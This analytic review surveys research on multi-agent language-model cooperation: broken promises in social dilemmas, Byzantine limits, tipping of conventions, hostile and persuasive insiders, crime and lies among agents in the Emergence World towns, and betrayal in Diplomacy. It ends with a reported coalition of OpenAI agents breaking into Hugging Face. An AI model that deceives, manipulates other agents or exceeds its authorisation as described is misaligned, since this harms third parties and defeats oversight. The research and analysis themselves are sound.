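| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
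| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Across all these groups, agents went against 49% of their announcements, and they had planned about 79% of these breaches. However, the plans are text that the models wrote and may not reflect what caused their choices. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept every promise in the weakest-link game, where it earned the highest possible payoff, but broke most of its promises in the volunteer's dilemma.

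Agents sometimes broke their promises in ways that helped the group. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 points each.

Honesty didn't always lead to cooperation either. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 went from breaking 97% of its announcements in the first round to 5% in the last, but it had mostly learned to announce that it wouldn't contribute, so its average payoff stayed close to the 5 points that players earn if nobody contributes. Claude became almost as honest over the same period but also learned to contribute more, and its average payoff rose from 5 to 6.07.

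How much an agent gained by breaking promises depended on the other players. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents gained nothing from it when they played only each other, because they all did the same thing. But a single GPT-5.2 agent among four Llama agents earned 4.15 points per round if it announced first and 6.31 if it announced last. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned 2.62.

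Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to a mismatch: Llama acts as if announcements were commitments, while the other models treat them as non-binding. That doesn't fit well with the Llama-only groups, where agents announced the expensive dish but nearly always ordered the cheap one. A diner who orders the expensive dish earns 5 more than one who orders the cheap dish, since both pay the same share of the bill. The gap of 1.55 between Llama and GPT-5.2 therefore means that Llama's rate of ordering the cheap dish was 31 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's. Llama had largely, but not completely, stopped cooperating with its exploiters.

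Llama agents did not always earn less than their partners. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 points more per round.

One side can earn more than the other without harming it. The text of *When Agents Lie* puts the payoff gaps in the El Farol game below 0.40, but the detailed results show a single Claude agent earning about 8.5 points more than each of the four Llama agents. The Llama agents lost nothing by this. They mostly stayed at home, which earns zero, and they did the same when they played among themselves.

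Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other in the diner's dilemma. Both first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive one. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5 as they became predictable to each other, but they did not become more cooperative and earned only 2 points each throughout.

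### Who supplies the enforcement

In all four experiments, the researchers' software did some of what a court, bank or police force would do in the real world.

| Experiment | What the agents decide | What the software guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Terms of contracts and mediators, and whether to use them | Payments, mediators' actions and accurate records |
| Gupta and colleagues | Fishing effort, fines and the community's rule | Collection of fines, honest vote counts and accurate reports |
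| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | The programs | The code an opponent reads is the code that runs |
| Shi and colleagues | Plans, announcements and actions | Accurate reports of every announcement and action |

The comparison of mechanisms gives the best evidence that incorruptible enforcement makes a difference. Contracts and mediators, which players couldn't cheat once they had accepted them, produced the most cooperation before selection. But repetition did almost as well after selection, and it requires no binding commitments. Players still need to recognise each other and know what happened in earlier rounds, and the software ensured both.

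The lake experiment only partly supports the claim. Its agents chose their own rules and decided whom to fine, so they supplied some of the enforcement themselves. But they couldn't refuse to pay a fine or falsify a vote. Only the simulations with rule-following agents measured what happens without punishment.

In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers displaced cooperative agents even though every program was open to inspection. Transparency is therefore not enough if agents can't use what they read to defend themselves effectively. Agents broke about half of their unenforced promises, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether penalties would have made them keep more.

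Contracts can work even if enforcement sometimes fails. In the example where a defector owes a cooperator 2 points, cooperating is still the better choice as long as the chance of collecting the payment is above 50%. If the defector owes only 1.2, the chance must be above 83%. Larger penalties can make up for unreliable enforcement, but only if the defector has enough to pay them. A hostile agent might bribe the mediator, forge the records or move its money out of reach before a payment is due. None of the four experiments let agents do any of these things.

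## How large a hostile minority a group of agents can withstand

In the experiments with contracts and fines, software that no agent could corrupt kept the records and collected the payments. A group of AI agents without such software has to rely on its own members, some of whom may secretly be working against it. More than forty years ago, computer scientists worked out how large a hostile minority a group can withstand, but they did so for machines that follow a fixed procedure. Language models can misunderstand a procedure, and other agents can talk them out of following it.

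### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, although some of the generals may be traitors. The generals represent processors in a computer system, and the traitors represent faulty processors that send conflicting information to different parts of the system.

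The basic task is for one general, the commander, to send an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible:

1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because that is what a loyal commander ordered.
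2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second honestly reports his order to the first.
3. The first lieutenant receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell them apart and has to attack in the second case too.
4. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to obey the order he received, so he retreats. Two loyal lieutenants have now done opposite things.

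A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what the commander ordered, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true versions, his own and the other loyal lieutenant's. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

In general, *n* agents can tolerate *f* traitors only if *n* is greater than 3*f*, so ten agents can tolerate at most three. The proof reuses the case of three generals. Suppose some method let six generals tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of two of the six. A traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would still work. Three generals could then tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

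Tolerating more traitors also takes far more communication, because the generals have to pass along reports of what other generals said they heard. With ten generals, up to three of them traitors, the method takes 3,609 messages to pass on one order.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit on the number of traitors. If the commander signs an attack order for one lieutenant and a retreat order for the other, the lieutenants can compare the signed orders and see that he is a traitor. They then apply a rule they agreed on in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict.

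To choose a plan, each general sends his opinion to the others in this way, and they all count the same list of votes. But traitors can vote too, so if seven loyal generals split 4 to 3, three traitors can join the smaller side and win by 6 to 4. Lamport and colleagues accepted this because neither plan can be very bad if the loyal generals are so evenly divided. Signatures don't prevent it, and traitors who outnumber the loyal generals can win any vote.

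The theorem assumes that loyal generals "will all do what the algorithm says they should". It also assumes that the number of traitors is fixed, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that hostile influence can spread among language-model agents. If three of ten agents are traitors, they need to recruit only one more to exceed the limit. Persuasion can also do harm without creating traitors, because the theorem guarantees only agreement, and the agents will still agree if a hostile one convinces all the others of the same falsehood.

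### Groups that fail to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement just by talking. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. The group succeeded if at least two thirds of its members voted to stop and all the honest agents had by then settled on the same number, which had to be one that an honest agent had started with. It failed if it hadn't stopped after 50 rounds.

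The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another, and they could have agreed at once by all adopting the lowest number proposed. Groups without any traitors succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones. Merely telling Qwen3-14B that there might be traitors lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

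The researchers added one to four traitors to groups of eight honest agents, and even one made successful agreement much rarer. The groups mostly ran out of time and hardly ever settled on an invalid number. Eight honest agents can tolerate three traitors under the classical limit, so most of these groups could have reached agreement with a suitable procedure. The traitors were also weaker than Lamport's, because they had to send everyone the same message.

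However, the traitors' instructions counted running out of time as a win, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have steered the group towards a number of their choice. Berdoz and colleagues also tested only two fairly small models from one family. A deadlock may be harmless if the agents are deciding whether to make a suspicious payment, but if they have to stop an attack, a deadlock lets it continue.

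### Committed minorities

Agents also have to agree on conventions, such as which name to use for something. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) measured how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few interactions and didn't know they belonged to a larger group.

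At the start, every agent remembered only successful interactions in which both sides had used the same letter. The researchers then added a committed minority that always used the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the whole group. The stronger letter is the one that groups of agents running that model adopted more often when they started without a convention.

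| Model | Group size | To overturn the weaker letter | To overturn the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

A simple model shows how a minority can win. Suppose each ordinary agent in a large group uses the letter it heard most often from its last five partners. An agent that meets several committed agents in a short time will switch, and others then hear the new letter from it too. If 16% of the group is committed, use of the new letter levels off at about 23%, but at 17% everyone eventually switches.

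Real language models favor one of the two letters, which shifts the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B had no significant preference in its first interaction, but it soon developed one. After failing first with M and then with Q, it went back to M 85% of the time. After failing in the opposite order, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences add up over many interactions and make one letter much harder to displace. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned Q even without any committed agents. Testing a single agent with no memory of the game would not have revealed this weakness.

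*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with four other models, calculated thresholds for large groups and many pairs of conventions. With one DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of the group could replace one word for an emotion with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. The paper also found that a minority too small to replace a convention directly can sometimes do it in stages. In one example, direct replacement took 17% of the group, but a committed 14% succeeded by first promoting a third option, which unsettled the old convention, and then switching to its real target.

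Such shortcuts are uncommon. When the minority had to establish an intermediate convention completely before moving on, fewer than 10% of the possible routes required less total commitment than a direct attempt. A minority that promotes the intermediate convention for too long may also get the group stuck on it. Flint and colleagues note that defenders could use the same method to move a group from a harmful convention to a safer one.

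These thresholds don't measure how many hostile agents it takes to corrupt a pro-social group. The agents had no reason to prefer one name over another, and switching made sense once enough of their partners had switched. An agent that cares about not harming people has a reason to resist even if most of the group disagrees. The results are more relevant to cases where any shared choice will do, such as choosing a message format or one of several equally good suppliers.

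### Hostile members of working teams

When agents work on a task as a team, the damage a hostile member does depends on who can correct its mistakes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted one faulty agent in teams of two to five agents running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% when each agent passed its work to the next in a chain, 10.5% when agents talked as equals, and 5.5% when one agent supervised several others.

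The supervisor usually saw more than one attempt at the same problem, which made errors easier to spot. Performance fell most on writing code, by 22.6%, because even a small mistake can break a program. Encouraging agents to challenge each other's work and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two systems where Huang and colleagues tested these changes.

Newer models are harder to mislead. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own, and then a coordinating agent chose the final answer. The table shows how often hostile agents made a GPT-4o group get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

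| Hostile agents out of five | All support the same wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

A single hostile agent has nobody to collude with, so the two figures in the first row should be about the same. The gap between them suggests that chance or small differences in instructions had a large effect. Even so, the groups did surprisingly well, given that five agents can tolerate only one traitor under the classical limit and three colluding agents would win any majority vote. The coordinator could compare the evidence for each answer instead of counting votes. With three colluding agents, the failure rate fell to 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra, although these figures seem to represent only four and two wrong answers.

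When Liu and colleagues had the three hostile agents send conflicting answers to different members, as Lamport's traitors do, only 5.7% of the answers changed from right to wrong. However, the groups took unauthorised actions in 74% of these tasks, compared with 49% when the hostile agents colluded. Some of these actions were trivial, such as saving the answer to a file that nobody had asked for.

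The coordinator is also a weak point. When the researchers made it hostile, it turned every correct answer into a wrong one. One hostile coordinator did far more damage than three hostile debaters, so the share of hostile agents alone is a poor measure of a group's safety.

Selfish members can weaken a group too, and a group that watches only for traitors would overlook them. *Even More Deception* (2026) examined a hidden-role game in which one player, the seer, can learn what others are hiding. Benevolent seers shared useful information in 53% of their statements, compared with 45% for malevolent seers and 37% for selfish ones.

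### Converting other agents

Hostile agents rarely changed other agents' minds in Liu and colleagues' debates. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with a correct answer switched to a wrong one. But debate could spread mistakes even when no agent was hostile. In one test, the agents only had to update an address, but a tampered file led them to an instruction to make a payment. An agent working alone ignored the instruction. In a group of five, two agents initially recommended paying, and after the debate all five did, so the coordinator sent the money.

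An insider trained to persuade can do much more damage. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), one reduced the other agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. Filtering messages wasn't enough to stop it, because its messages were well written and convincing. The hostile agents in Liu and colleagues' debates were instructed to argue for wrong answers but had no special training, so their low conversion rate probably understates what a skilled manipulator could achieve.

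The insider had the most influence when it could talk to every other agent and none when it could talk to only one. Training against an earlier version of the insider also helped the agents resist. Afterwards, they answered 71.3% of questions correctly without an attack and 68.8% with one. They resisted a different attack almost as well, though future manipulators may find methods that neither attack used.

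Some agents that appear to have been converted may only be complying. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compared what agents said in a debate with what they said off the record. When an agent had a social or professional reason to agree with its partner, it was more sceptical off the record than in the debate. Such an agent could return to its original view once the pressure is gone, but until then its public vote counts for the hostile side.

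Well-behaved agents can persuade others too. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested benign and misaligned ideas by giving one agent an idea to spread to others through messages. The two benign ideas, about the welfare of whales and of AI systems, spread in every model tested, while the two misaligned ideas spread only in some. This is mildly encouraging for pro-social AI, but even the benign ideas distracted agents from their work. In one run, the agents set up a project to preserve whale sounds. An idea that spreads easily among agents with no strong opinion may also fail to win back agents that have adopted a hostile goal.

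*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) tested agents with default, benevolent and malicious instructions in three-player games that pitted self-interest against the common good. The default agents tended to become more antisocial through contact with other agents, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse. Reinforcing character traits such as agreeableness worked better. The hostile share of a group can therefore grow while the group is working, as apparently happened when OpenAI's agents recruited one another in July 2026.

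*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that keeping a belief out of a group was easier than dislodging it once it had taken hold. Giving agents a belief in advance could make them accept almost anything others told them or nothing at all, depending on the belief. Developers could use this to protect agents from manipulation, but an agent that accepts nothing from others can't learn from them that it is wrong.

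## Simulated towns and strategy games with rival models

Most of the hostile agents planted in groups could only talk, vote or hand over bad work. In richer simulations, agents could also steal from each other, burn buildings, seize territory or kill. Researchers have put models with different dispositions into a simulated town, a war game and a prehistoric hunting ground. Peaceful agents did well in some settings and badly in others, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether the rules let alliances last.

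### Five towns with the same laws

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents for up to 15 days each. They work for Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

Each agent has a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and keeps a diary and a record of its relationships. It can visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools. Its energy falls constantly, and it dies if the energy reaches zero. Recharging takes credits. Agents earn these by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant.

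Agents can also give credits away or steal them. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to 10 credits, and nearby agents know who did it. An arsonist can set a building on fire for four hours, and nobody can enter it while it burns. Either crime could kill indirectly, because an agent needs credits and must be at home to recharge.

The prompt describes theft and violence as illegal but sets no fixed penalty. Agents can vote to punish or even remove an agent, but this requires 70% approval, so any four agents out of ten can block a punishment. The prompt is also inconsistent. It lists punching among the ways to gain influence, which every agent needs, but then describes violence as criminal. It also instructs the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict".

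The table combines crime counts from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about the study, with results from the paper. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson. Confirmed deceptions are statements that the town's records contradict.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of ten | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
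| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

A town's crime rate didn't predict whether it survived. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 4.6 crimes per starting agent per day, but the Grok town died out after about four days and the Gemini town lasted all 15. GPT-5 Mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they all died within seven days because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive.

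Within a day, Claude's agents had adopted twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a system of trust scores. They cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals, which Akkil and colleagues regard as rubber-stamping. Nobody in the town stole or burned anything, so the agents never had to use these laws against a criminal.

The same town had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent that still had credits told several others that it had none and would shut down without help. The count exaggerates the number of incidents, since a lie told to five agents counts five times. But exploiting neighbours' kindness is antisocial even when it isn't a crime, so the absence of crime is a poor test of whether an AI is pro-social.

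### Claude agents among arsonists

Only the mixed town shows what happens when well-behaved agents live with badly behaved ones. It had two agents running Claude, two running GPT-5 Mini, three running Grok and three running Gemini. According to the paper, two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all of them Kade's.

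Kade committed no crimes in the Claude town. In the mixed town, it committed none for nine days, while Flora kept burning down buildings. On day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. But Kade's stealing looks more like retaliation, because it stole only from the agent that had attacked it. An agent that had picked up the habit of stealing would probably have robbed others too. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so we can't tell whether it would have retaliated there too.

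Kade's instructions to take risks that other agents avoid may have contributed. Lovely ran on the same model in the same town, but its role was to act as the town's memory and conscience, and it committed no crimes.

Kade may also have committed no crimes in the Claude town by chance. If every action carried the same independent risk, Kade's rate of three crimes in 4,122 actions would give it about a one-in-four chance of committing none in its 1,826 actions there. But the other nine agents in that town also committed none, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

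Kade's retaliation, whatever its cause, didn't deter Flora, who burned 12 buildings on day 12. Kade could take Flora's credits but couldn't stop Flora from setting fires, and a lasting punishment would have needed votes from most of the town.

Grok's agents changed much more than Claude's, whose crime rate rose from zero to 0.04%. Crimes fell from 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. They committed 10 crimes in the mixed town, compared with about 105 expected at their old rate. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the law-abiding majority restrained them. If so, law-abiding neighbours had a far larger effect on Grok's agents than criminal neighbours had on Claude's.

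Mixing the models may have calmed Grok's agents just by breaking up a feud, without any influence from the town's norms. In the Grok town, the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator, who punched back within a minute, and theft and threats followed within 90 minutes. In the mixed town, Grok still ran the intelligence specialist, but Gemini ran the conflict mediator, which committed only three crimes in the whole run.

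Both Claude agents seem to have survived. Late in the run, they published a letter welcoming a planned new member, who would have raised the population from three to four. The new agent never appeared, although the town hall had marked the proposal as carried out. If both Claude agents were among the last three agents, Claude's share of the population rose from a fifth to two thirds.

The town did much worse at limiting harm, since seven of its ten agents died. Some may have died of neglect rather than crime, as GPT-5 Mini's agents did in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the number of crimes levelled off because the population developed some restraint, or because the behaviour had come to a natural end. But Emergence AI reports that this happened when the agents died, so there may have been fewer agents left to commit crimes.

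These results are weak evidence about any of the models. The company ran each set-up several times and says the broad pattern stayed the same, but its figures for each town come from one run that it considered representative. Without figures from the other runs, outsiders can't judge how often a Claude agent turns to crime or how often the Grok town collapses. The company also built the platform, wrote the roles and defined the crimes.

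Some of the study's figures also conflict. The web page gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown gives 237. The paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in that breakdown and 56 in another passage. One of Kade's three crimes was a threat, which the paper's definition of crime doesn't include. Akkil and colleagues have released prompts and logs, so others can check some of this. They don't claim to have shown what caused the differences, and they used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

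A good next step would be to rerun the mixed town with the models in different roles. If Claude committed crimes only when somebody burned its home, the main danger would be provocation. If it also began robbing harmless neighbours, the case for normative drift would be much stronger.

### Diplomacy and the single winner

In the towns, all ten agents could survive without having to beat one another. Several players can also survive to the end of the board game Diplomacy, but at most one can win outright. In June 2025, the media company Every released *AI Diplomacy*, in which language models play the seven great powers of Europe in 1901. The first power to own 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins.

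Before each set of moves, a model can send up to five messages, privately or to everyone. All the models then submit their orders in secret. Each army or fleet has a strength of 1, plus 1 for every unit that supports it. An army that attacks an equal alone fails, but an ally's support gives it a strength of 2 against 1. The game involves no luck, so a model advances mainly by persuading others to help it.

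Every (2025) tried 18 models, seven at a time, in dozens of games that lasted up to 36 hours. It reports that in one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed like it might win as Germany. OpenAI's o3 led a coalition to stop it, but secretly protected Germany from elimination and then won at the last moment. Keeping Germany alive may have helped o3 because the other powers had a reason to follow it only while they feared Germany.

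Anthropic's Claude models kept choosing peace in the game AI Diplomacy, even when it meant certain defeat. In a launch notice on Product Hunt, a website for new products, the game's makers wrote that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. The game allowed betrayal, so Claude's restraint gave up whatever chance of winning betrayal offered.

However, the rules make that disadvantage unusually large. Two allies can't both own 18 centres, because that would take 36 and the map has only 34. If they conquer everyone else and share the map equally, they have 17 each and neither has won. To win, one must then break the alliance and take a centre from the other, and both know this from the start.

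A model can keep its promises for dozens of turns and break them once, when its victim no longer has time to retaliate, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Under the rules, reputations don't carry over to the next game. If the same models met again and remembered who had betrayed them, o3 might have more trouble recruiting allies.

The board game's standard rules let the survivors agree to a draw, but Every's summary of the rules it used mentions only a single winner. Under a single-winner rule, an honest ally that helps its partner win still loses, and a power that survives peacefully to the end gains nothing. If the two strongest survivors could share a victory, betraying a reliable partner would often be an unnecessary risk.

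Bluffing is part of Diplomacy, and people who lie to their friends in the game may be honest elsewhere. So o3's deceptions show that it can keep up a false alliance for a long time, but not that it would deceive people who hadn't agreed to play. When Claude refused, it may have given up a chance of victory to keep its word, or it may have failed to adapt to a game in which everyone expects some betrayal.

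Every's stories are highlights from games with changing line-ups, so we can't tell from them how much deception contributed to o3's success. Duffy, Paech and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). The tested model always played France, and Devstral, a small model, played the other six powers. Each tested model played 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation before the moves.

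The two best models were o3 and Kimi-K2. The other powers stayed on good terms with o3, more so than with Kimi-K2, even though o3 usually built up a large army. This could mean that o3 was a good ally or that it was good at seeming like one.

But o3 didn't need to deceive anyone to do well, at least against weak opponents. When Duffy and colleagues banned all messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on average. With messages allowed, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance.

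Every has since used the game to study prompts with newer models, including GPT-5. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* recommends GPT-5 to users with time to write an excellent prompt and Claude 4 to those in a hurry. If a better prompt can substantially change how a model plays, its tendency to betray other players or stay loyal to them in one set of games may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

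### Hunters with moral instructions

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, made instructions the object of study. They used GPT-5 Mini for every agent in their main experiments and gave the agents four different moralities:

- Universal agents care about everyone and never rob or fight, even if others harm them.
- Reciprocal agents help those who care about others in return, and may fight the rest.
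- Kin-focused agents care only about their families.
- Selfish agents want to live long and have many children, but do nothing to raise them.

Two agents of each type begin in a prehistoric landscape. They lose health constantly and regain it by gathering plants or hunting. Killing an animal in a single round usually takes about four hunters, but the one that strikes the final blow gets all the meat and can share it or keep it. Agents can also give health to others, rob them or fight them.

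An agent loses 10 health points when it has a child. The child inherits its parent's morality and starts with only 3 health points, so it usually needs help to survive. The first agents start at age 10 and die by age 20, but a run lasts up to 80 steps, so a morality can survive only through descendants.

The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members at the end. Several types could survive in the same run.

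| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Everyone died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden moralities | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for universal agents. Kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful. They accepted help from universal agents and spent their surplus on their own children, until the family was large enough to support itself.

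That strategy failed when agents had only one round of talks before hunting. Kin-focused agents waited for clear commitments before joining a hunt and often didn't get them in time. In one run, a parent with 15 health points used 10 to have a child. It then gave the child 2 more points and starved, and the child died soon afterwards.

When food was scarce or talking time was short, reciprocal agents survived in every run that didn't end in extinction. They shared food with reliable partners and excluded free riders. This was harder when agents couldn't see each other's moralities, because reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperator for a selfish agent. Universal agents avoided that mistake by helping everyone, and they survived in all four runs with hidden moralities.

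The selfish agents still failed when moralities were hidden. They joined hunts, kept the meat and robbed weak neighbours. The other agents learned to avoid them, though this took about 30 steps longer than when moralities were visible.

Zhou and colleagues argue that universal agents have the advantage when it is hard to judge others. The runs with hidden moralities support this, but the runs with less time to talk don't, since reciprocal agents survived in three and universal agents in two. With only four runs per setting, a difference of one run means very little.

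### Selfish agents without allies

One run with scarce food shows how selfish agents can destroy each other. A selfish agent judged the only other selfish agent to be a rival for food and children, calling it "same type, most dangerous". It attacked at step 2, cutting the other's health from 20 to 14, and kept attacking. The victim never fought back. It tried to join the other agents' hunts, but they ignored it.

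At step 1, a reciprocal agent had proposed that the others band together and kill both selfish agents. A kin-focused agent killed the weakened victim at step 10. That left the attacker alone against the coalition, which killed it at step 15. Neither selfish agent left any children.

The selfish agents weren't instructed to attack each other. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selfish agents fail because they see no one as a teammate, so each faces a coalition alone. Antisocial AI systems might distrust each other in the same way, which would make the collusion that Yudkowsky and Soares expect less likely.

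But the killings were rare, and the two selfish agents in this run were unlikely to win from the start. Even if they had cooperated, they would have faced six others, one of whom wanted them dead before either had attacked anyone. A larger group of selfish agents might have had more reason to cooperate, and so would copies of one AI model that shared a goal.

The prompt also influenced the result more than this account suggests. It defined success for every agent as having many living descendants, but the selfish agents were told that their children "are on their own". Since newborns usually can't survive without help, this put selfish families at a disadvantage. An antisocial AI would feed its children if that served its goal, so the selfish agents were closer to bad strategists than to ruthless ones.

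Other instructions made coalitions against selfish agents more likely. Reciprocal agents learned from their prompt that their group consisted of reciprocal and universal agents. Every agent had to record in a memory form whether the last hunter had shared fairly, whether it was a free rider, and whom to recruit for retaliation. A reminder prompted each agent to check whether it had carried out its retaliation plans. Zhou and colleagues write that no prompt scripted the proposal to eliminate the selfish agents. That may be true of the exact plan, but the form required agents to look for free riders and plan retaliation.

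The rules also made robbery unattractive. With the standard settings, a robbery between equally strong agents succeeds 60% of the time. The robber takes 3 health points if it succeeds and loses 1 either way, for an average gain of 0.8. Gathering three plants gives 9 points without risk, as long as there are plants. Selfish agents might have done much better if robbery had brought larger gains.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that each agent's behaviour follows its instructions, and claim only that the instructions don't determine which type survives. This is a fair defence, because the same kin-focused prompt did well in the standard setting and badly when food was scarce. In the standard setting, kin-focused families also dominated in seven of eight runs with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5. But the researchers didn't test these two models in the other three settings, and every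 setting used the same lopsided definition of selfishness.

### When an alliance can last

The hunting ground rewards lasting alliances most strongly. Agents need partners for the next hunt, and an agent that cheats its partners loses access to food it can't easily get alone. Children need support for several steps, and several types of agent can survive together. Pro-social agents get the full benefit of repeated dealings, while their opponents' instructions stop them from cooperating.

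The board game Diplomacy strongly rewards alliances early on but punishes them at the end. A model that can't form alliances will struggle to advance, but one that never betrays its allies can win only if nobody betrays it first. This favors agents that can seem trustworthy for a limited time. A contest between AI systems would be similar if one of them could gain permanent control, because the losers could never retaliate.

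Emergence World is somewhere in between. All ten agents can survive, and they depend on each other's votes for grants, so each has a reason to stay popular. But an arsonist can keep burning buildings without losing anything it needs, unless most of the others agree to act. In the Gemini town, the violence continued for 15 days without killing anyone or forcing the agents to make peace, so lasting alliances were useful but not necessary.

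This may explain why peaceful Claude models kept a whole town alive but lost at Diplomacy. But the Claude models were different versions playing under different rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alliances. GPT-5 Mini's results vary even more. Its agents died within a week in the town, but in the hunting ground they negotiated hunts and raised families for generations. The hunting prompt gave detailed instructions for remembering and planning, which the town agents didn't get.

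None of the three studies tested the same models while varying only how long an alliance could last. This would be easy to test in Diplomacy by letting two allies share a victory once they control the whole map. If o3 still betrayed Gemini when the two could win together, o3's disposition would be a more likely explanation than the rules.

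## What AI agents have done outside simulations

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents joined forces and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and nobody had planned it as an experiment in cooperation. The incident shows that a coalition of AI agents can form without human direction. It also provides some evidence about AI in defence, because Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the intrusion.

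### A coalition of about 1,200 agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents improvised.

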